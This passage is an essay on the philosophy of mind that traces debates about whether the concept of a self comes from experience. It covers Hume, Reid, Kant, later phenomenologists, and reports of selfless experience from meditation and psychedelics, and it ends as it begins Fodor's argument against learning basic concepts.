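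### Could we believe in a self without having an idea of one?

Hume could accept that we can't help believing in a self and still deny that we have a clear idea of one. He had explained how we come to mistake a series of related perceptions for a single unchanging thing. Similarly, most people can't help believing that time passes, but when asked how fast it passes, they may find that they don't know what they mean.

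Reid knew that Hume might respond in this way to any supposed counterexample. He compares Hume's method to an inquisition that asks only one question: "Is the prisoner an impression, or an idea?" If the prisoner is neither an impression nor a copy of one, the court sentences him "to pass out of existence". Reid objects that this gets scientific method backwards. He says that we should judge a theory of the mind by the facts, and that it is a fact about human nature that we have certain conceptions. This is a fair answer about extension, since Hume agrees that we have a conception of it, but it is less effective about the self, because Hume denies that we have the conception at issue.

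Reid has a better argument, taken from Locke. People can combine and separate simple notions but can't create them, just as they can rearrange matter but can't create a particle of it. So error and prejudice can't give us a new simple notion, and any we have must come from nature. Hume should agree, since he also thinks that the imagination works only with materials supplied by impressions. This is a problem for his claim that we invent a hidden self. He can find materials for the notion of something unchanging, but he says there is no impression of a perception's belonging to anything. If so, people couldn't have invented the notion of an owner of perceptions, even by mistake.

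To be consistent, Hume must say that people have no notion of an owner of perceptions, and that their only mistake is to treat a series of perceptions as one thing. He and Reid therefore disagree about what someone thinks when they notice a pain. For Hume, they think of the pain and its connections with other perceptions, while for Reid they also think of somebody who is in pain. Reid's description seems closer to how we ordinarily experience pain, but Hume could reply that it describes how we talk rather than how we experience pain.

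Reid also asks why Hume believes in his own impressions. Hume can't prove that they exist, because every proof would have to rely on consciousness, and no one can prove that consciousness is reliable. He believes in them because he can't help it, but he also can't help believing that he is the one who has them, at least when he leaves his study. Reid calls him only half a sceptic, because he attacks every common belief except one, which he accepts without proof. Reasoning also relies on things we can't prove, since a mathematician must take some axioms for granted. If we trust consciousness and reason without proof, Reid sees no good reason not to trust the natural belief that our thoughts have a subject.

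The comparison is a strong reply to anyone who rejects the self merely because nobody has proved that it exists. But Hume's objection was that he could find no idea of it. He knows what a pain is because he has felt one, so he can say that he understands the belief that he is in pain but not the further belief that something has the pain, even if the two beliefs are equally irresistible.

Reid also appeals to the practical importance of the belief. He asks what would become of justice if one set of ideas made a promise, another broke it and a third received the punishment. Hume has a better answer than Reid allows. On the bundle view, the perceptions of the person who promised and of the person who broke the promise belong to one connected system. We hold a republic to a treaty after everyone who signed it has died, and we might hold a person to a promise on similar grounds.

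### Newton's method and an innate concept

People who call Reid an empiricist usually have good reasons. He wants philosophers to study the mind by observation and experiment, as anatomists study the body. He says that a complete history of a child's mind, from its first sensations to its first use of reason, would probably teach us more than all the theories philosophers have produced. He also appeals to common sense, by which he means the principles that our nature makes us believe and that we rely on in everyday life without being able to give a reason for them. These appeals seem very different from the proofs of Descartes and Leibniz.

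Someone can use observation to discover that a concept doesn't come from experience. *Thomas Reid on Linguistics and Philosophy of Language* (2025) calls nativism a common theme in Reid's works, in great contrast to Locke's. Hume saw this at once and complained that Reid's draft "leads us back to innate Ideas". He was right by his own definition, since he had used "innate" for what copies no earlier perception. Reid also goes further than Leibniz on the central point, saying explicitly that the conception of a mind comes from neither sensation nor reflection, so he can't just be restating Locke in different words.

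Reid may not use "conception" to mean what philosophers now mean by having a concept. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Problems from Reid*, James Van Cleve thinks that when Reid says perception involves conceiving of an object, he means that we apprehend the object directly, not that we bring it under a concept. If Reid meant the same when he said that a smell makes us conceive of a mind, then smelling something would make us apprehend the self directly, and we would experience a self after all. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that the mind is unlike anything we are conscious of. But Reid also thinks that we perceive a table's hardness directly, through a feeling that is nothing like hardness, so he could have said that we are aware of ourselves in a similar way.

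## Kant: the "I think" is neither copied nor inborn

Reid says that sensations make us think of a mind because human beings are made that way. Kant thought this kind of answer conceded everything Hume wanted. Kant agreed with Hume that we find no self when we look inward, and with the rationalists that experience doesn't supply the thought "I". But he denied that anyone is born with the thought. In his view, it comes from something a mind does whenever it combines its experiences.

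### Beginning with experience and arising from it

In *Of the difference between Pure and Empirical Knowledge*, which opens the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant says that all our knowledge begins with experience but need not all arise out of it. Our minds would never start working if objects didn't affect our senses, but the mind may add something of its own to what it receives.

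Kant's main examples are the *categories*, very general concepts such as substance and cause that he thinks we use in all our knowledge of objects. He allows that we can look in experience for the "occasional causes" that lead us to produce them. Jonathan Bennett, in a note to his version of the *Critique*, explains these causes as events in experience that trigger the concepts. So far Kant's view is much like Descartes's and Reid's, but he says more about what happens after the trigger.

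Vanzo, in *Leibniz on Innate Ideas and Kant on the Origin of the Categories*, suggests how this might work for substance. Someone judges that a stone is grey and that some water is cold. The mind looks for regularities in everything, including its own acts, and notices that both judgments ascribe a property to a thing. If it attends only to this shared form, it arrives at the concept of something that has properties and is not itself a property of anything. This concept includes neither greyness nor coldness, although experience prompted the judgments that led to it.

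Vanzo discusses an obvious difficulty. We can't judge that a stone is grey without concepts, and Kant thinks we can't acquire a concept such as "stone" unless we already have the categories. Perhaps the mind reflects on something simpler than a judgment, such as combining several glimpses of one object. Locke could also ask why this isn't just reflection, which he counts as experience. Kant's argument about the "I" answers Locke better, because it is meant to show that we couldn't have the experience at all without being able to think "I".

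### Three notes and one listener

In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant says it must be possible for the "I think" to accompany all my representations. *Representation* is his general word for the contents of the mind, including what Hume calls impressions and ideas. The "I think" doesn't have to actually accompany each one. A woman absorbed in a film isn't thinking about herself, but if she could never think of what she sees as something she sees, then on Kant's view it would be nothing to her.

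Suppose three people in separate rooms each hear one note of a three-note melody. Together they hear every note, but none of them hears the melody. Now suppose one person hears all three notes but completely forgets each one as the next begins. She doesn't hear the melody either. To hear it, she must hear the last note as following the other two.

Kant's own example, in the first edition, is counting. If I forget that I added the units before me one after another, I will never know how many there are. His argument can be put in steps:

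1. To hear a melody, count or make a judgment, I must combine several representations.
2. Being conscious of each of them separately is not enough, because my consciousness of the first note tells me nothing about the second.
3. The senses give me the notes but don't combine them. Combining them is something the mind does, and Kant calls it *synthesis*.
4. I can combine them only if I can count them all as mine, so that I could think "I hear this note, and I heard those".

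Without such combination, Kant says, I would have "as many-coloured and diverse a self as I have representations".

The example also suggests why no single impression could supply the thought that one subject hears all the notes. If a special feeling of self came with the first note, it would be one more item to combine with the others. If a similar feeling came with the second note, the listener would have to compare the two before she could take them to be feelings of the same self, and to compare them she must already have both in one consciousness. An unchanging feeling would not help either, since she could find out that it was constant only by connecting its earlier and later stages.

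Empiricists usually reply to arguments from priority, like this one, that the mind needs only an ability beforehand. That reply has some force here. A listener may be able to keep the notes together without a concept of herself, and Kant's claim about what must be possible doesn't obviously rule this out.

Kitcher's reading of Kant in *Arguing for Apperception* meets this objection but narrows the argument. On this reading, Kant asks what makes it possible to know something and to know one's reasons for it. Someone who judges that there are four strokes on a page must be aware that she judges this because she has counted one, two, three and four. An ox might have an image of the same four strokes, but it couldn't recognise them as four. So Kant has a good case that beings who give themselves reasons need to think of their representations as belonging together, but a weaker case that someone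 who merely enjoys a tune needs to do so.

Kant says that part of his principle is analytic, or true just because of what the words mean. That part is the claim that all *my* representations must meet whatever conditions make them mine. Kitcher points out that this tautology would be uninteresting if no representations belonged together in one consciousness, so the argument depends on cases like counting, where they plainly do.

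Commentators also disagree about how much unity of consciousness Kant's argument needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Arguments* (2009) reports Robert Howell's view that it isn't enough for me to be able to attach "I think" to each part of an experience in turn. Howell thinks Kant must show that I can be conscious of all the parts together, and that Kant fails to show this for every experience. The article replies that being able to attach "I think" to each part in turn may be enough. I count last week's headache and today's bell as mine without having both in mind at once. But I need to recognise that my states are connected in ways that yours and mine are not, as when a memory of the headache is my reason for refusing a drink. When such connections break down, as in multiple personality, we are inclined to say there is more than one subject.

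### Where Kant sides with Hume

Kant calls the attempt to deduce the nature of the soul from "I think" alone *rational psychology*. He thinks it relies on *paralogisms*, arguments that look valid but aren't. In *The Dialectical Inferences of Pure Reason*, he says that the "I" is in all our thoughts but contains no trace of intuition, his term for the direct presentation of a particular thing, as when we see a tree. Hume had likewise found only perceptions. Kant says we know the subject only through its thoughts and might as well call it X, the "I or he or it (the thing) which thinks".

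One of the arguments Kant rejects closely resembles the melody example. If several people each think one word of a line of verse, no one thinks the whole line. Rationalists inferred that a thing made of parts couldn't think it either, since each part would have only part of the thought. They concluded that whatever thinks must be simple, that is, without parts. Kant calls this the "Achilles", or mightiest, of such arguments, but says that nobody can prove its main premise. For all we can tell from the concepts involved, several substances acting together might have one thought, just as the motions of a body's parts make up the motion of the whole body. The melody example shows that the notes need one listener, but not that the listener has no parts.

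Kant also explains why the argument is so convincing. We can't observe another being's thinking, so to imagine a thinker we put ourselves in its place and lend it our own "I". We can't divide this "I", so we suppose the other thinker must be indivisible too. Leibniz had reached the general idea of substance by considering that other beings could also say "I". Kant thinks we learn nothing about what those beings are by doing this. The "I" seems simple only because it has no definite content, and the thinker may still be complex, just as a blank sheet of paper may have a complicated structure.

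The argument that the self is a substance fares no better. In *The Paralogisms of Pure Reason*, the second-edition version of the chapter, Kant sets it out roughly like this:

1. Whatever we can think of only as a subject exists only as a subject, and is therefore a substance.
2. We can think of a thinking being, considered just as thinking, only as a subject.
3. So a thinking being is a substance.

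Kant objects that the premises use "think of" in different senses. The first premise is about objects that we might also meet in experience, while the second is only about the place I give myself in my own thinking. It follows only that when I think about my existence, I have to treat myself as the subject of the thought. Similarly, a photographer is always behind the camera when taking a picture, but we can't infer from this what photographers are made of.

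This objection also applies to the Cartesian answer to Hume. Even if we can't conceive of a pain without someone who is in pain, we can't conclude that this someone is the kind of substance rational psychologists need, one that doesn't pass away. Kant says we find nothing permanent when we look inward.

The identity of the "I" also doesn't prove that a self lasts. The listener thinks of herself as the one who heard all three notes, but this means only that she thinks of them with the same "I". In a note to the first edition, Kant imagines a row of substances, each passing its whole conscious state to the next, as one ball passes its motion to another. The last would remember everything as its own, though it had not existed at the start. So even though a melody takes time, the argument about the "I think" supports only a minimal self.

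The philosopher Moses Mendelssohn had tried to prove that the soul is permanent from the assumption that it is simple. A simple thing has no parts, so it can't break up, and Mendelssohn argued that it couldn't gradually shrink to nothing either. Kant replied that consciousness has degrees, so a simple soul might fade until nothing was left. He added in a note that one could imagine without contradiction a simple substance splitting into two, or several fusing into one. He didn't trust these speculations, but used them to show that his opponents were speculating too.

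Kant says that a person's permanence during life is evident, because a human being is also something we perceive with the outer senses. But he concludes that we can't know what the soul is, which counts equally against those who say it is material and those who say it is a simple spirit. He also thinks I am conscious *that* I exist, though this awareness is a thought and doesn't show me what I am.

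So Kant keeps the concept of a minimal self and rejects the rationalists' proof of a lasting one. But he wavers on whether the "I" is a concept at all. He begins the chapter by calling "I think" a concept or, if we prefer, a judgment. A few paragraphs later he says that we can't even call the "I" a concept, only a bare consciousness that accompanies all concepts. If the later statement is right, Hume could reply that Kant's exception to the copy principle has almost no content.

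### Original acquisition

In his reply to Johann August Eberhard, a professor at Halle, Kant explained how concepts can be neither innate nor copied from experience. The reply, *On a Discovery*, appeared in April 1790 (Allison, Heath and colleagues, 2009). In its full title, Kant mocks the claim that an older critique had made his own superfluous.

In the reply, Kant says that his philosophy admits no innate representations. We acquire all our representations, but we acquire some of them *originally*. He took the term from legal theory, where it applies to acquiring property that nobody owned before. Someone who catches a fish in the open sea, for example, acquires it without getting it from a previous owner. Likewise, the mind makes the concept of cause, which did not exist until then, rather than taking it from objects. Only the ground of this activity, meaning the mind's capacity to work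 in this way and no other, is innate.

Vanzo thinks Kant disagrees with Leibniz here mostly about words. Both hold that we are disposed from birth to form certain concepts, that we form them on the occasion of experience and with the help of reflection, and that their content doesn't come from the senses. Leibniz calls such concepts innate, and Vanzo argues that Kant avoided the word mainly because he associated it with the doctrine that God puts concepts into our souls. Vanzo is right that Kant's categories are innate if the word doesn't imply that doctrine.

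Kant says little in these passages about how we acquire the "I". Kitcher takes him to mean that it isn't innate either. On this reading, we have an inborn tendency to check whether our representations belong together, and this checking produces the thought of a single "I". That would explain why Kant says both that the unity of consciousness comes before experience and that the mind has to bring it about.

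Kant's account improves on Reid's because it addresses De Rosa's complaint that triggering doesn't explain a concept's content. Kant can say that "I" is about a subject because we use it to think of our representations as belonging to one consciousness. Unlike Leibniz, he doesn't have to assume that we are unities, only that we unite our representations, which a system with many parts might also do.

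### Why not say that the concept is implanted?

Near the end of the argument, Kant considers a compromise between deriving the categories from experience and treating them as the mind's own product. On this view, they are dispositions that our creator implanted in us at the start of our existence and matched to the laws of nature. Vanzo identifies Kant's target as the German philosopher Christian August Crusius.

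Kant objects that an implanted concept would show how we must think, not how things are. If God had implanted the concept of cause in me, I couldn't say that the sun's heat makes the wax melt, only that I am so made that I can't think of the two events any other way. Kant says this is "exactly what the sceptic most desires". And if someone said they felt no such compulsion, I would have no answer, because people can't argue about how they happen to be made. In much the same way, Hume had ended his discussion with anyone who claimed to perceive a simple self.

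The objection is awkward for Reid. If he says that our constitution compels us to believe that a smell has someone who smells it, Hume can agree and treat the compulsion as a curious fact about human beings. Kant wants to show that the concept of a self makes experience possible, so that whatever we experience has to fit it.

But as Vanzo points out, the objection shows at most that implanting can't explain why objects of experience *must* fit the categories. It doesn't rule out implanted concepts. If Kant's own explanation of that necessity is sound, it would still hold if surgeons had wired the categories into our brains, so the origin of a concept is a separate question from our right to use it.

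One could also turn the objection against Kant. He admits that we can't explain why we have these categories and no others, and he claims that they hold only of things as they appear to us. In the case of the self, though, he follows his own rule by treating the "I think" as a condition of our thinking and denying that we have any right to turn it into knowledge of what thinking beings are. Reid trusted his natural belief in a lasting mind, but Kant thinks that having to think of myself as one subject is no evidence that I am one simple thing.

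### Could association be enough?

Hume's best reply is that experience doesn't need anyone to put it together. When the last note sounds, fading ideas of the earlier notes are still present, linked to it by resemblance and causation. Hearing a melody might be nothing more than this. The three people in separate rooms don't hear the melody because one person's perceptions leave no such traces among another's. If somebody then thinks "I heard all three", that thought is a further perception, about the earlier ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this theory starts with the advantage of economy, because it uses only perceptions and the ways they cause one another.

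The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a Kantian answer. Hume could say either that each perception is conscious of itself or that there are further perceptions of perceptions. Either way, the awareness of one note is distinct from the awareness of the next, so they have no subject in common. Hume can't fix this by putting both awarenesses in the same bundle, because only the perceptions in the bundle are conscious of anything, not the bundle itself.

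This answer assumes that the same subject is conscious of each note. The encyclopedia says that no reasonable person would want to deny this at the start, but Hume does deny it if "the same" means strictly the same. He could also say that a single complex perception takes in all three notes. He would then have to explain what makes it single, and he admitted in the *Appendix* that he couldn't explain what unites our perceptions. Kant's side also has a gap. The encyclopedia reports Paul Guyer's objection that Kant hasn't ruled out that we might recognise the unity of our mental states through introspection.

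Kitcher's answer doesn't start from a single subject. Association might bring the word "four" to mind whenever someone has seen four strokes. But to judge that there are four, she must treat what she has counted as her reason, and be aware of doing so as she judges. If she only noticed the judgment afterwards, she could not have made it for that reason. Kant draws a similar contrast with weight. Association can lead me to expect a feeling of pressure when I lift a stone, but when I say that the stone is heavy, I make a claim about the stone.

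Hume can't easily dismiss this, because he gives reasons himself. He presents his survey of impressions and ideas as grounds for the copy principle, not just as what brought the principle to mind. But Kitcher's answer doesn't prove that a mind has an owner distinct from its states. Kitcher says Kant was mainly concerned with how different states belong together, not with what makes a state mine. A follower of Hume could therefore say that the perceptions in a bundle are linked as reasons and conclusions as well as by resemblance and causation, and that "I" refers to the whole system. This would keep much of the bundle view, but the follower would still have to say which impression gives us the idea of a reason.

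## The rival answer: inner awareness presents a self

Hume, Reid and Kant all deny that we find a self by looking inward. Other philosophers say that having any experience makes us aware of a self, and that we can derive the concept from this awareness.

### Locke and Berkeley on knowing oneself

In *Of our Threefold Knowledge of Existence*, a chapter of the *Essay*, Locke says that we know God's existence by proof, the existence of other things by sensation, and our own existence by intuition, which means seeing that something is true without a proof. If I know that I feel pain, he argues, I am as certain of my own existence as of the pain's. If I doubt everything else, the doubt itself makes me perceive that I exist. This argument resembles Descartes's, but Locke says that experience convinces us that we have "an internal infallible perception that we are".

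Elsewhere in the *Essay*, Locke defines knowledge as perceiving that ideas agree or disagree. By that definition I need an idea of myself before I can know that I exist, and in the chapter Locke doesn't explain where that idea comes from. Hume could agree that the pain is certain and ask what the word "I" adds.

George Berkeley thought that ideas are passive and that a mind is active, so no idea can resemble a mind. But in the 1734 edition of his *Principles of Human Knowledge* he added that we have a *notion* of the mind, because we understand what the word means. He said that we know our own existence by inward feeling or reflection. He therefore rejected the copy principle in this one case, but still traced the notion to a kind of experience.

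Berkeley also anticipated Hume's conclusion. In a passage he added to the *Three Dialogues* in 1734, one speaker objects that Berkeley's principles imply that a person is only "a system of floating ideas". The other replies that he is conscious of himself as one thing that perceives both colours and sounds, and that a colour can't perceive a sound. Hume could reply, as he could to Kant, that a further perception might be about both the colour and the sound. So Berkeley has to rely on his claim to be conscious of a single self, which Hume reported he could not find in his own experience.

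### Chisholm: to notice a feeling is to notice oneself

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm argued in *On the Observability of the Self* (1969), and again in *Person and Object* (1976), that Hume had misdescribed what he found. In the later book, Chisholm regrets that Sartre, Russell and Carnap, who came from opposed traditions, all denied that we are directly aware of the subject of experience.

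Chisholm begins with states that he calls *self-presenting*. There could be many people in a room without my knowing it, but it couldn't *seem* to me that there are many people in the room without my knowing that it seems so. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When I am in a self-presenting state, such as feeling sad or seeming to hear a voice, I know directly that I am in it.
2. Every self-presenting state is a state of the person who knows about it.
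3. To know directly that I am in some state is to know myself directly.
4. So whenever I am in a self-presenting state, I am directly aware of myself.

People are sometimes depressed without realising it, which seems to refute the first step. In his more exact version, Chisholm claims only that a depressed person's depression is certain *for* that person, meaning that nothing is more reasonable for them to believe, however sure or unsure they feel. This is easier to defend, but being fully justified in believing that I am depressed is not the same as being aware of anything, so the revised step is less useful for explaining where the concept of a self comes from.

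Chisholm also compares inner awareness with seeing. We see a table by seeing its colour and shape, and we don't complain that these hide the table from us. Similarly, he says that what we apprehend when we apprehend heat or cold, love or hatred, "is simply oneself" (quoted by Howell (2010), in *Subjectivity and the Elusiveness of the Self*). Sydney Shoemaker, another American philosopher, made the same comparison, noting that it would be odd if we could perceive the sun's risings but never the sun. If Chisholm is right, Hume came upon himself whenever he noticed a feeling of cold, but didn't realise it because he expected to find something else as well.

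### Does a feeling need an owner?

The comparison assumes that a feeling belongs to a person as a colour belongs to a table. Hume denies this because he thinks perceptions don't need an owner. If he is right, sadness is not a state of anything, and someone who notices it has not thereby noticed anything sad. Hume can even accept the comparison with the table, because he thinks our idea of a table is also just an idea of a collection of qualities. The comparison does show that his standard is demanding. If tables are as hard to find by that standard as selves are, failing it doesn't distinguish selves from ordinary objects.

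Chisholm could borrow the Cartesian answer that to be in pain is just for someone to hurt. But then we would know about the owner by understanding that pain requires one, not by perceiving it. That is closer to Price's view than to Chisholm's, and it would not explain where we got the concept of an owner.

Chisholm also argued, in a passage Traiger (1985) discusses in *Hume on Finding an Impression of the Self*, that Hume's report commits him to a subject of experience, since Hume says that *he* looked and found only perceptions. Hume could restate the report without "I", as "a search occurred, and then a feeling of cold". But he would still need something to combine the results of many searches before he could say that none had revealed a self. This is a fair demand, but it is Kant's demand for unity again, and it doesn't show that Hume perceived a self.

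Howell grants that feelings belong to a self but thinks the comparison with the table fails. We can hear a cat's meow without perceiving the cat, and we can watch the sky brighten before the sun appears. So we can sometimes perceive something that belongs to a thing without perceiving the thing. Perhaps perceiving an *intrinsic* property, one that the thing has in itself, is enough. We can't see the roundness of a record without seeing the record, but we can listen to the concerto recorded on it and lose all awareness of the disc.

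Howell argues that we usually become aware of a thing through its intrinsic properties only because we perceive them *as* part of it, and that our experiences are an exception. When I see a red apple, the redness seems to be on the apple, not in me. If somebody asks whether I think it is raining, I look out of the window rather than search my mind for a belief. I can look at a table and think "that", meaning the table, but when I introspect, I can pick out only a pain or a thought in this way, never whoever has it.

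Howell's explanation works better for seeing and believing than for moods. A man in a bleak mood may find the whole world dreary, but he can also notice the mood, and will then naturally say that he is gloomy. Howell could reply that the man is using a concept of himself that he already has. That possibility is the difficulty for anyone who wants to derive the concept from inner awareness. A child who watches a whale is looking at a mammal, but doesn't get the idea of a mammal just by looking. Similarly, even if sadness is a state of me, noticing it will give me the concept of a self only if I notice it as somebody's.

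Castañeda (1979), in *Philosophical Method and Direct Awareness of the Self*, tested Chisholm's account against how we use "I" and how we report other people's thoughts about themselves, and concluded that it fitted neither. If a woman hears a recording of her own voice without recognising it and thinks "she sounds tired", she is thinking about herself but would not say "I sound tired". Direct awareness of someone who happens to be me is therefore not enough for me to think of that person as "I".

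### Shoemaker: self-awareness without identification

The woman misidentified the speaker because she had to work out whose voice it was. Shoemaker argued that we are not aware of ourselves in this way when we introspect. According to the University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* (2004), he thinks perceiving an object normally gives us information we can use to recognise it again. I notice the torn pocket on my coat and use it to find the coat later, though I may take somebody else's by mistake. When I have a headache, I don't find a person with a headache, check that person's features and conclude it is me. In *Introspection and the Self* (1986), Shoemaker counts this lack of identification as evidence that introspection is not a way of perceiving oneself.

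People do identify themselves in mirrors, sometimes wrongly. Shoemaker answers with a Marx Brothers scene in which one brother pretends to be another's reflection. To find out whether a figure in a mirror is me, I might wave and see whether it waves back. But this works only if I know that I am waving, and I don't find that out by identifying another figure as myself. If I always needed some observed feature to identify myself, I would first have to know that the feature was mine, and so on without end.

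If Shoemaker is right, Hume's search could not have succeeded. Even if Hume had found something simple and constant among his perceptions, he could not have told from its appearance whether it was himself. His failure is therefore poor evidence that there is no self, and it does not support the bundle view either. Shoemaker thought, in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Identity* (1963), that his argument against perceiving the "I" worked equally well against the bundle view.

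The objection doesn't show that we are unaware of ourselves. Shoemaker also denies that we perceive our pains as objects, since a pain doesn't give us a further sensation of how it looks from our point of view. Yet we are obviously aware of our pains. Howell points out that if perceiving something requires a sense impression of it, we perceive neither our pains nor ourselves, and if it requires only perceiving one of its properties, we seem to perceive both.

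Rationalists may see another argument from priority here. If I must be able to think "I" before I can take anything I observe to be me, I can't have got the concept by observing myself. But an empiricist can explain more simply why I can't mistake someone else for myself in introspection. A family doesn't need their doorbell to indicate which house the visitor is at, because it rings only in their own. Introspection may likewise need no way of distinguishing me from other people, because it only ever gives me information about one person. If so, my inability to make this mistake shows neither that I had a concept of myself beforehand nor that introspection presents a self.

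### A subject in every experience

Some philosophers therefore say that we are aware of ourselves without observing ourselves. In *Self-awareness*, Galen Strawson (2022) argues that all experience involves a subject, because an experience is always an experience for someone or something. On his view, the subject need not outlast the experience or be anything over and above it. In a step much like Chisholm's, he then argues that to have an experience is to experience having it, and that to experience a property that something now has is to experience that thing. He concludes that every subject of experience experiences itself.

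Strawson insists that this awareness requires no introspection or concepts and includes no sense of "me" or "mine". Newborn babies have it, and so do sea snails if they feel anything. He can answer the objection about the cat because a meow is separate from the cat, whereas he thinks an experience is part of what its subject is at that moment.

He also thinks Hume would not deny that there is a subject in this sense. But in Hume's imagined mind that contains only hunger, Strawson's subject would be nothing more than the hunger. And since a sea snail could have this kind of self-awareness without any concept of a self, the awareness can't be enough to give anyone the concept. Strawson is right that a mirror can reflect things without being aware that it does, but reflecting things doesn't give the mirror an idea of a mirror.

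The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi makes a stronger claim about what experience is like. In *For-Me-Ness*, he and Kriegel compare seeing an apple with remembering a banana. The two experiences differ in object and in kind, but each is like something *for the person who has it*. Zahavi and Kriegel call this shared feature *for-me-ness*. They claim that it is part of what every experience is like, which goes beyond saying that an experience has to occur in somebody, as riding requires a horse.

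Zahavi and Kriegel deny that for-me-ness is an extra sensation. We notice it by attending to what stays the same when the taste of lemon changes to mint, whereas we notice the taste of lemon by comparing it with other tastes. So they can accept Hume's report that he never caught himself without a perception. On their view, he was looking for another item among his experiences and overlooked what was common to the way he had them all.

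But several things stay the same from one experience to the next. Each of my experiences is conscious, and each seems to be happening now, so we need a reason to call what stays the same a "me". Zahavi and Kriegel compare seeing a lemon with blindsight, in which people with brain damage can respond to things they say they can't see. They say both states carry information about the lemon, but only conscious seeing presents it *to* someone. A critic could accept the comparison and reply that it shows how conscious states differ from unconscious ones, but not that we experience an owner of those states. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, whom they criticise, holds roughly this view. He agrees that a person's interests and history shape how things appear to that person, but denies that we experience a subject.

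Zahavi and Strawson also use their terms differently. Zahavi has called for-me-ness "mineness", while Strawson says that basic self-awareness includes no sense that an experience is mine. They may be describing the same thing. But a theory of where the concept of a self comes from can't be vague about whether this awareness includes such a sense, because taking an experience to be *mine* is exactly what having the concept enables someone to do.

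### Reports of experience without a self

Some people with schizophrenia complain that they find thoughts in their minds that are not theirs. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger takes this to show that experiences need not seem to be one's own, which would count against the claim that every experience presents a subject. Zahavi and Kriegel reply that these patients are complaining about thoughts that *they* are having. The patients may lack the feeling of having produced the thoughts, but not the feeling of experiencing them. This reply seems right, since the patients would have nothing to complain about if they were not experiencing the thoughts themselves.

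Meditation and drugs provide harder cases. In *The Elephant and the Blind* (2024), Metzinger collects more than 500 reports of "pure awareness", a state in which meditators say they are conscious but notice little or nothing else. According to New Books Network, he drew on a large study of meditators in 57 countries. The review *The Quality of Consciousness* adds that the reports came from an anonymous online survey. The reports show that many practised meditators in many places describe such states. But people chose whether to take part, and nobody could check what they had experienced. Many forms of meditation also come with teachings about the self, which may affect how people describe their experiences.

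The review *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators* describes a smaller study that asked more detailed questions. Nave and colleagues studied 46 experienced meditators after three weeks of training in the Theravada Buddhist tradition. They used detailed interviews and statistical analysis to examine six aspects of the meditators' experience, including where they felt they were, whether they felt in control and whether they had a first-person perspective. The main change was a loss of the boundary between oneself and the world. This was associated mostly with changes in the sense of control and, less strongly, in the sense of location. Meditators with more practice tended to report greater changes, but the correlation was weak to moderate. Because Theravada Buddhism teaches that there is no self, the effects of practice are hard to separate from those of expectation. Someone may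 also lose the sense of where they end and the world begins while still being the subject of what they feel.

The most extreme reports come from people who have taken the psychedelic drug 5-MeO-DMT. The writer Michael Pollan described terror and an explosion of his "I", then a thought that occurred "though there was no longer a thinker to have it". The philosopher Chris Letheby concludes from such reports that some experiences include no self-awareness at all. Raphaël Millière distinguishes six forms of self-consciousness and argues that all of them can disappear. They include thinking of oneself as oneself, feeling one's body as one's own and feeling one's thoughts as one's own.

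Day and Zahavi disagree in *Psychedelic ego-dissolution* (2026), which analyses the themes of 411 written reports about this drug. They point out that the wording is often ambiguous, that the writers themselves call their descriptions inadequate, and that the reports describe strong emotions. They think people lose their familiar or definite sense of who they are but keep a very basic self-awareness. Zahavi has defended this view for decades, as Metzinger has defended the view that there are no selves, so both sides already had a position to defend when they interpreted the reports. The argument from emotion also assumes that an emotion must belong to somebody, which Hume denies. Without that assumption, Pollan's terror does not show that somebody remained.

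The questionnaires have a similar problem with wording. Day and Zahavi note that the Ego-Dissolution Inventory asks people to rate statements such as "I lost all sense of ego" from 0 to 100 without explaining what "ego" means. Someone who gives a high rating may mean that she forgot her name and job, or that nothing seemed to be happening to anyone. Even Day and Zahavi think that much of the dispute is verbal. In later work, Millière accepts that all conscious experience has for-me-ness but doesn't think this is enough to call it self-consciousness.

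These reports are also hard to interpret because people write them from memory. Someone who says "I had an experience with no I in it" remembers the experience as her own, and Zahavi's side could infer that it must have seemed to be hers at the time. But memory can add an owner later, just as someone who was absorbed in a film afterwards remembers it as a film that she watched. If she merely has no memory of a sense of self, rather than a memory of lacking one, that doesn't prove the other side right either, because a drug that disrupts the mind this severely might have stopped her from remembering whatever sense of self she had.

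If some of these reports are accurate, then not *every* experience presents a subject. But we could still get the concept of a self from ordinary experience, and the reports might even support that claim. People who lose their sense of self for ten minutes may realize from its absence that they normally have one. Hume would then be wrong to say that ordinary experience contains only particular perceptions such as heat and love. To draw that conclusion, we would need to know that these people had lost their sense of being a subject, and not just their sense of having a body, being somewhere or controlling their thoughts. The existing reports are too vague to settle this.

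### From the present moment to a lasting self

None of these authors shows that inner awareness presents a self that lasts through a life. Locke says we are conscious of our own existence in each act of thinking, but elsewhere allows that one person's consciousness might pass from one substance to another. Strawson's subject may exist only briefly. Zahavi thinks many changing experiences can share the same first-personal character. But my experiences and yours both have such a character, and we don't conclude that you and I are one subject. Zahavi can reply that your experiences aren't given to *me*. But to apply that test to what I felt yesterday, I would need to know that it was given to me, and I can't go back and check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that you can't know by introspection alone that you were thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk. At most, you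 can know that you now have a vivid memory of doing so.

However, we may not need to experience a lasting self in order to derive the concept of one. Hume already allows that we have the ideas of simplicity and of sameness through time. He lacks only an impression of something *having* a perception. If inner awareness gives us that impression, even for a moment, we could combine the idea of having a perception with the other two and think of one simple thing that has a person's perceptions for seventy years. We would understand this concept even if no such thing existed.

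So the rival view could explain both concepts if it could explain the minimal one. Its most defensible versions say that we are aware of ourselves simply in having experiences, whether or not we think about ourselves. A newborn could have that awareness without being able to think "I". To show that the concept is derived, defenders of this view would have to explain how a child gets from this awareness to thinking "I" without relying on a concept the child already has.

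## Can a basic concept be learned, or only triggered?

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) argued that nobody can learn a basic concept, because they would have to use it in order to learn it. If he was right, a child can't learn the concept of a self by attending to her experiences, whatever she finds in them. Rationalists would then have an argument for their view that doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the self.

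### Fodor's argument

Fodor starts from an experiment that psychologists used to study how people learn concepts. An experimenter shows someone cards with coloured shapes, asks which ones are "flurg", a made-up word, and says after each answer whether it was right. The person may guess at first that the flurg cards are the ones with circles, then work out that they are the green ones. She has learned what "flurg" means, but she hasn't acquired the concept GREEN (philosophers of mind write the names of concepts in capitals), because she already needed that concept to make the correct guess.

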